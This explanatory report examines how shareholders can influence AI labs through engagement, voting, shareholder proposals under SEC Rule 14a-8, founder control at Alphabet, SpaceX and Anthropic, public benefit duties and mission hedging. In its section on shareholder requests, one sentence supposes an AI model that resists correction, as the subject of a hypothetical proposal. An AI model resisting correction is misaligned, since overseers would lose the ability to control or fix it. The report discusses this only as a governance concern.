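Engagement can win commitments that cost little and are easy to check, mostly from companies that were already close to making them. There is much less evidence that it makes a company do less of its main business. An AI lab might publish a testing policy because investors asked, but delaying a profitable model is more like cutting total emissions, because both can mean giving up revenue from the main business.

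### Why voting could beat selling

A letter from shareholders is more persuasive if they can outvote managers who ignore it. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) argues that if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, voting produces the best result for society, while selling shares generally does not.

Suppose a precaution would cost a company C and prevent harm of H to the rest of the world. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company pays s × C. The other shareholders pay the rest. If the shareholder gives other people's welfare a weight of λ, where 0 is complete selfishness and 1 means caring about others as much as oneself, they vote for the precaution when:

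**λ × (H − (1 − s) × C) > s × C**

For a small shareholder, s is almost zero, so the right-hand side is negligible. Any such shareholder with λ above zero votes yes whenever H is greater than C.

The paper's example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have voted for it only if they valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about one cent. The paper gives no evidence that the family took part in the decision. Burning the chemical would have cost a saver with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market 19 cents.

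In the model, selling shares works less well than voting because each seller bears a cost while selfish investors buy many of the shares. Nobody sells and no company changes unless the most caring investors would pay most of the cleanup cost themselves. A successful vote, like a tax, makes every shareholder pay, including those who voted against it.

The argument partly applies to AI. If delaying an AI system cost a lab's shareholders $10 billion, a founder with 10% of the shares would lose $1 billion, while the saver with $500,000 would lose about $100. The saver might even support the delay for selfish reasons, because an AI catastrophe could kill shareholders too. The model behind the argument ignores harm to shareholders. US agencies typically value preventing a death at $10 million or more. At that rate, losing $100 is worthwhile if the delay reduces the saver's risk of death by one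 in 100,000.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is. Shareholders in AI companies disagree widely about this, and they have to guess what competitors will do. Burning DuPont's waste would have kept it out of the river whatever other chemical companies did, but delaying one lab's AI model may achieve little if a rival releases a similar one.

A vote to slow the whole industry would slow the rivals too, but it would cost the saver much more. If AI companies made up 30% of the market and lost a fifth of their value, the saver would lose $30,000. In the basic model the saver would still vote the same way, because the benefits grow along with the costs. But Broccardo and colleagues point out that people may vote against a change across their whole portfolio if each further dollar they lose hurts more than the last, and $30,000 is a large part of many people's retirement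 savings.

The model's most serious mismatch with reality is in how voting works. It gives shareholders a binding vote in proportion to their shares, but most US shareholder proposals are advisory and founders control several AI companies. The authors expect founders to make engagement harder by using dual-class shares, which give some holders extra votes. Savers also rarely vote directly, so a fund manager has to ask them what they want, pass the vote on to them or advertise how it will vote.

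In the model, selling is the better strategy if most shareholders are purely selfish. The paper adds, outside the model, that a small and highly motivated group may also do better by selling, because every famous seller makes news. Campaigners who fear extinction may be in that position unless they can first persuade ordinary savers to share their concern.

### What investors have asked AI companies to do

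In the public document *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the Norwegian fund's chief executive and head of governance, set out what the fund expects of companies on AI. They hold boards accountable for how their companies develop and use it. They want companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to let independent parties verify and regularly audit them. They also want additional controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" to people or society. They support comprehensive regulation and want companies to work constructively with the people writing it.

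Norway's wealth fund sent its views to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). In 2025, it discussed governance or sustainability at 1,498 company meetings, including 422 where it raised climate change and 16 where it raised data privacy. Its published list of topics has no entry for AI, which may be included in the "other" categories, so it is hard to tell how firmly the fund has followed up.

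The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, runs the main investor coalition on ethical AI. As of November 2025, the coalition included 64 investors with $11.3 trillion of assets, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025). It presses technology companies to build human rights into how they develop, buy and use AI, and to disclose their policies. It emphasises the risks of bias, discrimination and privacy violations.

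Publishing AI principles is the easiest of these steps to count. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that nine companies did so for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Without a comparison group like Heeb and Kölbel's, nobody can tell how many of these 28 companies acted because of the coalition. Oracle, Uber, Spotify and the chipmaker TSMC still had no principles, and some companies without them had persistently ignored investors' letters. A company can also publish principles without changing any of its products.

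New York City made a much more specific request. On 4 February 2026 the city's comptroller, Levine, asked Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the human rights risks in its work for the US Department of Homeland Security, including the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and to publish the findings that were not commercially confidential. His *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) argued that Palantir had reversed its position. In 2020 the company said it had deliberately avoided working for ICE's deportation arm, but recent press reports described a growing role there. Levine also warned that the contracts could make it harder to recruit and keep staff, and noted that Airbnb and Uber had commissioned similar assessments.

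The request was well designed because anyone could check whether Palantir had published an assessment, but the investors had limited leverage to enforce it. New York's city and state pension funds had exposure to $900 million of Palantir shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026). That was well under 1% of the company, and Levine acknowledged in his letter that founders and executives had disproportionate voting power. He did not say what the city would do if the board refused. By May, campaigners were questioning the investors too. The Business and Human Rights Centre asked the state fund to respond to concerns about its own Palantir holding, according to the Centre's *NY State Common Retirement Fund responds regarding its investment in Palantir* (2026).

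The coalition's and New York's efforts concentrate on privacy, discrimination and other human rights, and the Norwegian document covers the gravest dangers in a sentence about additional controls. None of the three is mainly about catastrophic risk, jobs or energy. Investors came closest to a direct request about catastrophic risk in the letters that asked Anthropic to delay its IPO.

Investors who engage, like those who sell, find it easier to object to present harms than to a future loss of control over AI. But they could easily turn the Norwegian fund's call for independent audits into one checkable request, such as that a lab let outsiders test its most capable model before releasing it.

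### How hard an investor may push

US law places the tightest limits on pressure from the investors with the most votes. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it to the SEC. Investors that do not seek to influence control of the company can usually file a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must file the longer Schedule 13D, which requires them to explain their plans and report important changes within two business days. BlackRock and Vanguard own more than 5% of a great many companies, so having to file Schedule 13D would be a serious burden for them.

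In February 2025, SEC staff published guidance that narrowed what passive shareholders can do. A passive shareholder can still discuss its views with managers and explain how those views affect its votes. But it may lose its passive status if it presses for a specific change, for instance by stating or implying that it will vote against directors unless the company agrees. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies, then resumed them more cautiously. The guidance is the staff's interpretation of the law and does not bind courts.

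A large manager can still vote against a director whose company ignores a risk, as long as it does not use the vote as a bargaining tool. Losing that leverage matters, because Heeb and Kölbel's letters worked by spelling out a threat that companies could already have found. But BlackRock had become less active on climate before the guidance. Its climate engagements peaked in 2022, and Derrien and colleagues link the decline to the political backlash against sustainable investing.

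New York City and the Norwegian fund own far less than 5% of the largest AI companies, so they can threaten more openly. But the law can treat investors that agree to act together as a single group and add up their shares. Exchanging views does not normally create a group, but agreeing on how to vote might, so coalitions usually let each member decide its own votes.

Antitrust law creates a different risk. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their large stakes in competing coal producers, and their membership of climate coalitions, to push the producers to mine less coal, and that this had raised energy prices. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a few claims but let most of the case continue. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the judge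 did not decide whether the managers had coordinated a cut in production.

The states' theory could matter a great deal to investors who want AI to slow down. An index fund manager owns shares in several competing developers, just as it does in several coal producers. A manager that asked one lab to accept outside testing would be hard to accuse of restricting supply. But if several managers agreed to press every lab to train fewer models, they would be asking competitors to limit their output together, which is close to what the states accuse the three of doing with coal. The managers could say they wanted to prevent a catastrophe, not raise prices, but US courts have generally not accepted public safety as a defence for an agreement among competitors to restrict competition.

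## Shareholder proposals, votes and founder control

When private talks fail, a shareholder can put its request to the company's other owners. In the United States, it does this by filing a shareholder proposal, which the company prints in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting. Without this, the shareholder would have to mail its own document to every owner, which would be very expensive at a company like Alphabet. The SEC first required companies to include shareholder proposals in 1942, under what is now Rule 14a-8, and in September 2026 it proposed abolishing the rule.

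Even with the rule in place, shareholders cannot force much on an AI company by voting. Most proposals are advisory, and the founders hold more than half the votes at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

To file a proposal, a shareholder must have held voting shares worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The SEC proposed a scale of this kind in 2019, as IR Impact reported in *SEC proposal highlights differences on shareholder proposals* (2019), and adopted it in 2020. Before that, holding $2,000 of shares for a year was enough.

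Because of the waiting period, most public shareholders of the newly listed labs cannot yet file proposals. Someone who bought SpaceX shares on the first day of trading must wait until June 2027, and a first-day Anthropic buyer must wait until November 2027. These investors' first proposals will therefore probably appear at the 2028 meetings.

A proposal can be at most 500 words. The company must normally receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, so Alphabet's deadline falls in late December. Most AI proposals for 2027 were therefore not yet public in early December 2026.

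The company can leave out a proposal that misses these requirements or falls under one of the 13 substantive grounds that Gensler (2022), then SEC chair, mentioned in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Proposed Amendments to Rule 14a-8*. For example, the company may already have done what the shareholder wants, or doing it may break state law. The most important ground for AI is "ordinary business", which lets a company refuse a proposal about its day-to-day operations unless the proposal raises a policy issue that is significant for that company and does not try to micromanage.

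In January 2024, SEC staff rejected Apple's argument that a request for a report on its use of AI concerned ordinary business. A proposal to delay a particular model would be much easier to exclude, which helps explain why most AI proposals ask for a report.

If the proposal goes ahead, the company prints its reply next to it. Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on its 2026 ballot. One asked for a report on the data Alphabet uses to train AI, and the board replied that the company's existing governance provided comprehensive oversight.

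Shareholders can resubmit a proposal that lost, but the company can refuse it for three years after the last vote if support in that vote was too low. The minimum is 5% if the proposal has been voted on once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times.

### The SEC stops refereeing

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, which said the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. When the staff refused, the company generally included the proposal. The process gave both sides a free and fairly quick way to settle the dispute.

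In November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop giving views on almost all such requests for the 2026 season because of a backlog after the government shutdown, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026). A company could instead declare that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff would reply that they did not object, without checking the basis. When Zepralka and colleagues wrote, companies had sent the SEC 191 notices and received 158 of these replies. In the other 33 cases the company had withdrawn its notice or not asked for a reply.

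Companies do not seem to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate than before. Without an SEC letter to point to, they had more reason to fear a lawsuit, and six shareholders sued over exclusions (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

At Amazon, however, the change may have made a difference. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and four reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). At the 2025 rate, two or three of the seven would have reached the ballot. The numbers are small, and Amazon may have picked weaker proposals to challenge in 2026, so this is only suggestive evidence that the change helped the company.

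On 14 August 2026, SEC staff stopped responding altogether to companies' notices that they intend to exclude shareholder proposals. A company that excludes a proposal must still give the SEC and the shareholder its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement.

A month later the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It argued that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule, and that a federal rule has discouraged states from writing their own. State law and each company's bylaws would then determine whether shareholders could put anything on the ballot.

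The SEC also wants to give managers more freedom to cast shareholders' votes as they like on proposals that a company leaves off its proxy card, the form on which shareholders give managers their votes. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) outlines the change. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares, but most will not, so managers could often defeat a proposal with the votes of shareholders who had never heard of it.

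A separate SEC proposal would end the notices in which shareholders publicly urge others to vote a certain way.

*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports an SEC estimate that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals cost it about as much as it made in profit every two minutes in 2025. McRitchie, a shareholder activist who opposes the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research in which a company's shares rose by an abnormal 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. That result is weak support for AI proposals, because their demands are different and they have not been passing.

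Public comments closed on 20 November, and McRitchie expects that the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season.

### Proxy advisers

Because a large fund votes at thousands of meetings a year, many funds buy research and voting recommendations from proxy advisers. The two largest advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

In 2026, social proposals at large and mid-sized US companies won an average of 34% of the vote when the proxy adviser ISS supported them and 10% when it did not, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). For governance proposals, the figures were 41% and 17%. The gap probably exaggerates ISS's influence, because ISS tends to support the kind of proposal that its clients already like.

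Proxy advisers are under political pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on them, accusing them of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas". In January 2026, according to Zepralka and colleagues, an SEC official questioned whether a fund manager that routinely follows an adviser's standard recommendations is meeting its duty to clients. Glass Lewis had already announced that in 2027 it would stop issuing a single house recommendation and tailor its advice to each client's views.

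Shareholders who file AI proposals may therefore find it harder to win a large block of votes by persuading one or two advisers. They would have to persuade more of the big fund managers directly, which takes staff that a church pension plan usually lacks.

### What shareholders have asked about AI

Zepralka and colleagues counted 12 AI proposals at American companies in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. No AI proposal in their 2026 count had won a majority, and median support was about 10%. The table shows some of the main requests at the largest technology companies. IBM has also received at least one AI proposal since 2025.

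| Request | Filer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how the company uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows | AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions | Apple 37.5% (2024) |
| Report on the risks of how it obtains and uses data for AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Microsoft about 36% (2024); Alphabet 12.3% (2025) and 12.2% (2026); Meta 9.9% (2025) and 10.2% (2026) |
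| Report on whether it can meet its climate targets as its data centres grow | Trillium, a sustainable fund manager, at Alphabet; others elsewhere | Amazon 20.1% (2025) and 18.4% (2026); Alphabet 7.3% and Meta 6.9% (both 2026) |
| Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Vancity, a Canadian fund manager | Alphabet 9.3% (2026) |
| Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for a United Church of Canada pension plan | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) |
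| Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing, a Christian fund manager | Alphabet 1.5% (2026) |

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Proposals that shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026 won nearly the same support each time, so much of the most recent fall must come from new proposals that few shareholders supported. For example, a request for Amazon to set up a worker-focused AI advisory council won almost no votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution.

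These results affect which proposals can be resubmitted. The data proposal has had two votes each at Alphabet and Meta and won less than 15% at each company, so both could refuse to put it to a vote in 2027. Amazon's climate proposal cleared 15% in 2026 but would need 25% in a third vote to be eligible again.

None of the requests in the table is about catastrophic accidents or loss of control over AI systems. Zepralka and colleagues don't list either danger among the themes for the 2026 season. The closest theme they list is military and dual-use AI, and the others include privacy, misinformation, energy and jobs. The data proposal does mention risks to "public welfare", but these are risks from the improper use of data.

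Rule 14a-8 does not seem to prevent shareholders from filing proposals about losing control of AI. A request for a report on how Alphabet would keep control of a model that resisted correction would look much like the AI proposals that companies have already printed in their proxy statements. Shareholders find present harms easier to document, and they may also expect a proposal about control to lose so badly that they could not refile it.

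A shareholder can also withdraw a proposal in return for a concession, which many regard as the main goal. This has rarely happened with AI proposals. About 90% of the 50 filed since 2024 have gone to a vote, and companies excluded or shareholders withdrew the other five or so. Three years of campaigning have therefore produced only about five such deals at most.

### Alphabet's vote on equal voting rights

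Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten, and its Class C shares have none. Insiders own almost all the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of the company's shares and 58.9% of its votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, so no proposal can pass if both oppose it.

In June 2026 Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, and a pension plan run through NorthStar Asset Management asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years. Alphabet reported the vote totals to the SEC on 11 June, but not how each class voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates the outside vote by assuming that every Class B vote went against the proposal. It therefore subtracts about 8,358 million votes from the total against, because the 835.8 million Class B shares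 carry ten votes each.

| | All votes (millions) | Without Class B (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| For | 3,847 | 3,847 |
| Against | 8,503 | 145 |
| Abstained | 20 | 20 |
| Support | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Glass Lewis gives 31.2% for the same vote, because it leaves out abstentions.

The 95.9% estimate depends on the assumption about how Class B shares were voted. Alphabet's directors and executives own 92.2% of those shares and had strong reason to follow the board's advice. If the owners of the other 7.8% had all voted for the proposal, support among outside shareholders would have been about 80%. So the exact figure is uncertain, but the founders' votes almost certainly defeated a proposal that most other voters wanted. The vote on Alphabet's executive pay would also have failed, with an estimated 40.7% in favour instead of 80.75%.

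The AI proposals would have failed even without founder control, because most outside investors also opposed them. By the same method, support for the proposal on training data rises from 12.2% to 37.6%, misinformation from 9.3% to 28.6% and AI oversight from 3.7% to 11.5%. Founder control does explain why Alphabet keeps unequal voting rights.

Founder votes make it harder to resubmit an AI proposal because they count towards the refiling thresholds. If well over a third of outside voters support a proposal, its filer would normally expect to return and build on that support. At Alphabet, the same outside support amounts to 12% of the total vote, and the company can refuse to put the proposal on the ballot again.

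Meta's shareholders voted in 2026 on a similar proposal to give all shares equal votes. It won 26.5% of the vote, although Glass Lewis calculates that a majority of outside shareholders supported it. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes.

### Suing the directors instead

A lawsuit is a better explanation than the AI oversight proposal for Alphabet's creation of a board risk and compliance committee in October 2025. Pension funds had sued Alphabet's directors over the company's antitrust troubles, and in a settlement that became public in mid-2025, Alphabet agreed to set up the committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with moving the company before the vote, since Alphabet mentioned the new committee when it opposed the proposal.

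That was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Page and Brin could not use their voting majority to block it. A court may be the only place where other shareholders of a founder-controlled company can challenge the founders without being outvoted.

Shareholder suits accusing directors of failing to oversee risk are hard to win. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no system for overseeing food safety. Directors of an AI lab who never discussed their models' dangerous abilities would be open to the same kind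 of claim, but directors who received regular safety reports and then made a bad decision would probably not be liable. Shareholders also tend to sue after the harm has happened, so these suits are a poor remedy for a catastrophe, though the prospect of being sued may persuade a board to ask more questions.

### SpaceX

Musk holds about 85% of SpaceX's votes, so the other shareholders would lose even if they all voted together. They also cannot easily sue, because of the arbitration clause that the American pension leaders opposed before the IPO.

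Arbitration is private, so other shareholders may learn little from the evidence. The arbitrator's decision need not guide later cases and can almost never be appealed. In September 2025 the SEC said that it would no longer treat clauses requiring arbitration as a reason to delay an IPO. Delaware changed its law the same year, and lawyers generally read the change as banning such clauses, but SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

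Texas is also friendlier to managers when shareholders sue. Since 2025 it has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for bringing a derivative suit. Investors expected SpaceX to be worth $1.8 trillion when it listed, and 3% of that is $54 billion.

If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, state law will matter more for proposals. Texas lets companies limit proposals to shareholders who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, have held it for six months, and solicit support from the owners of at least 67% of the votes. A large pension fund could easily meet the first two conditions, but at SpaceX it could reach 67% only by soliciting Musk.

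In 2026, ten other companies asked their shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, up from none in 2025, according to Cooley. Of the 26 votes since 2024 on moves to Texas or Nevada, 88% passed, although Cooley estimates that support among outside shareholders averaged only 43%. At companies with a controlling shareholder, it averaged 30%.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's structure also leaves the public without control, but it divides power between the founders and a trust. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and pays them nothing.

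If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public shareholders decide the outcome. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

However, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the right to choose most of the directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 it had four: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but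 not an AI safety body.

Critics have long doubted that the Trust could constrain the company's owners. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the IPO, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the arrangement. Mowshowitz reads the new documents as still letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees support them, so the Trust constrains the founders mainly when the employees do not. This is a real constraint because many employees joined Anthropic out of worry about AI, but it depends on who works there in future.

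Outside investors can do very little if the Trust fails. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), they can enforce its terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. About a third of Anthropic's equity is non-voting, and 10% of the rest was worth roughly $100 billion in early December. Nobody who first bought at the IPO can qualify before November 2027. The founders' company, Anthropic and the trustees have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

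Shareholders also have no say in whether Anthropic releases a model. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether its risk assessments and plans are adequate. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that other developers are creating the same dangers anyway. Sharma says investors should still ask how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between them.

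### What public benefit directors owe

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expected it to be the most valuable company with this legal status.

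Delaware law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. A director who makes an informed decision without a conflict of interest meets the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision. Suppose Anthropic's safety team wanted another three months to test a model, at a cost of $5 billion. If the directors agreed, a shareholder who sued over lost profits would almost certainly lose. If they instead released the model on time after considering the team's concerns, a shareholder who sued over safety would probably lose too.

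Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, 2% would be about $32 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and a large pension fund could easily meet it. Customers, employees and members of the public cannot bring the claim, even though the directors must consider their interests. Someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary liability law.

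A successful lawsuit might not achieve much. A court could order directors to reconsider or stop a decision, but directors would rarely have to pay damages unless they had a conflict of interest. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it is pursuing its public benefit. That report may give investors more useful evidence than a lawsuit would, although the law doesn't generally require an outsider to check it.

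Public benefit status is not necessarily permanent either. By default, a Delaware company can drop it with the approval of its board and a majority of its shareholders' votes. xAI, then a separate company incorporated in Nevada, gave up similar status in 2024 without announcing it.

### Does founder control make AI safer?

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects a lab from investors who care only about profit. If the directors of an ordinary company postponed a major model and the share price fell, a hedge fund could buy a few percent of the shares and campaign to replace the directors. That campaign would fail at Anthropic, because the Trust chooses most of the board and the founders outvote all other shareholders on the remaining seats.

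The votes at Alphabet give this argument some support. Outside shareholders wanted equal voting rights and lower executive pay, but most of them opposed even mild requests for reports on AI. If Page and Brin gave up their extra votes, the investors who took over would probably not demand more caution, and might demand less.

But the same protection would work just as well for founders who became less careful or wanted to move faster, because public shareholders could not stop them by voting. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $29 billion at the price on 3 December. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave each with nearly $6 billion. They also have a desire to beat rivals that is unrelated to money. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as downplaying how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. In his summary, the company will not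 slow down unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to competitors if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

Founder control does not seem to hurt investors' returns, at least at first. Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, shares of technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes probably did not cause the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. But the difference makes it harder to persuade fund managers to support campaigns against founder control.

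The safety of founder control depends on the founders, and the two listed labs differ in what happens if they are careless. Anthropic has independent trustees, a rule for when its founders disagree, and a date on which their control ends if enough of them leave, while at SpaceX one man holds 85% of the votes.

Even someone who trusts a founder has little reason to accept limits on lawsuits. The argument about profit pressure justifies protecting a board that delays a model, but an arbitration clause also protects directors who never asked whether the model was dangerous.

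## Reasons to keep AI shares

Some investors keep their shares in SpaceX or Anthropic even though they fear what these companies are building. They may plan to spend the gains on making AI safer, want to back the developer they trust most, or hope that managers will listen to them as shareholders. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders of either company, so others with the same fears may see little point in staying.

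### Mission hedging

A charity that fights lung cancer might do more good if it owned tobacco shares. If tobacco companies persuade politicians to weaken advertising laws, more people will smoke and the charity will have more work to do, but its shares will also rise, giving it more money to do that work. If smoking dies out, the shares will lose their value just as the charity stops needing the money. Roth Tran calls this strategy mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). According to the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), the idea grew out of a controversy over the Gates Foundation, which the Los Angeles Times had criticised for investing in companies that harmed the people it was trying to help.

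In Roth Tran's model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then an unpredictable event changes both the amount of harm in the world and the value of those investments. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. If V is the good that one more dollar would do, moving a dollar from an ordinary investment into the harmful company changes the expected good by:

**average V × difference in expected return + covariance of V with the difference in return**

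The covariance is positive if the company does unusually well in the situations where money is most useful. That can happen because damage accelerates, as when developers threaten the last piece of a species' habitat, or because a charity's programme helps in proportion to the size of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

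Donors worried about AI have applied the same reasoning to AI companies. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An AI share doubles in value if progress is fast and halves if it is slow, while a broad fund turns $1 into $1.25 either way, so both have the same expected return. Suppose also that a dollar donated to safety work does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. A dollar invested in the AI share and later donated then does (2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 3.25 units of good on average, compared with 2.5 for a dollar invested in the fund.

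But money may arrive too late to help in the fast future. Researchers take years to train, and a donor whose shares rise sharply a month before someone builds a dangerous system may find little worth funding. If the values of money in the two futures are swapped, the AI share does only 1.75 units of good.

| Good done by a donated dollar | AI share | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 if progress is fast, 1 if slow | 3.25 | 2.5 |
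| 2 either way | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 if progress is fast, 3 if slow | 1.75 | 2.5 |

In this example the AI share's advantage is 0.375 × (F − S), where F and S are the good a dollar does in the fast and slow futures, so the AI share does more good only if F is larger than S. A donor who thinks the first and last rows are equally plausible has no reason to prefer either investment.

The essay *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which uses forecasts from 2022, mostly assumes that money is worth more when AI progress is fast, because other people have less time to find the same solution. It also tries a model in which a donor's wealth grows until AI transforms the world, so fast progress leaves less time for growth. No reasonable assumptions made hedging worthwhile in that model. The essay acknowledges that it has no strong justification for choosing either approach.

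The strategy also suits only investors who will spend the gains on the problem. A pension fund, for example, has to spend any extra money it earns from AI shares on pensions. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that she was not arguing against divestment in general, and that a university with broad educational aims could still sensibly sell its fossil fuel shares.

### Whether AI shares track AI progress

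The example assumes that the AI share always rises when progress is fast. The essay estimates that a simple portfolio of AI-related shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. From 2008 to 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with performance on AI tests, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15.

With a correlation of 0.3, the share in the example would double 65% of the time in the fast future and 35% of the time in the slow one. Even with the values that favour hedging, it would do about 2.73 units of good, compared with the fund's 2.5. That small advantage has to make up for the risk of a concentrated, volatile investment. Under most of the assumptions tested in the essay, a dollar did more good in a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

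The correlation is probably higher now. When the essay appeared, AI was a small part of Google's business and no frontier lab was publicly traded. In September 2026, AI shares fell after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, as a hedger would expect. But one lab's shares could fall even if AI advanced quickly, if a rival made the breakthrough, and the public still cannot buy shares in OpenAI directly.

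Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so the hedge pays off only if AI progresses faster than they expect. If the AI share rose by half in the fast future instead of doubling, holding it would produce 2.5 units of good with the favourable values, no more than holding the fund.

### Backing the lab that seems safest

In early 2024 three American philanthropies bought just under 250,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. The Ford Foundation paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*.

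Omidyar Network (2024) praised Anthropic's record on transparency and safety. It also praised the company's trust, which it saw as a buffer against investor pressure. It hoped that shareholders who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect that mission, even with a small stake. Ford's head of mission investments liked Anthropic's willingness to put safety ahead of speed to market. The president of Nathan Cummings called the purchase "the ultimate learning opportunity".

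The philanthropies' stake had grown more than 30-fold by June 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs*. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) put the gain at about 50-fold by October, which would make the original $7.5 million worth about $375 million. The philanthropies could use that money to fund a great deal of work on AI's harms.

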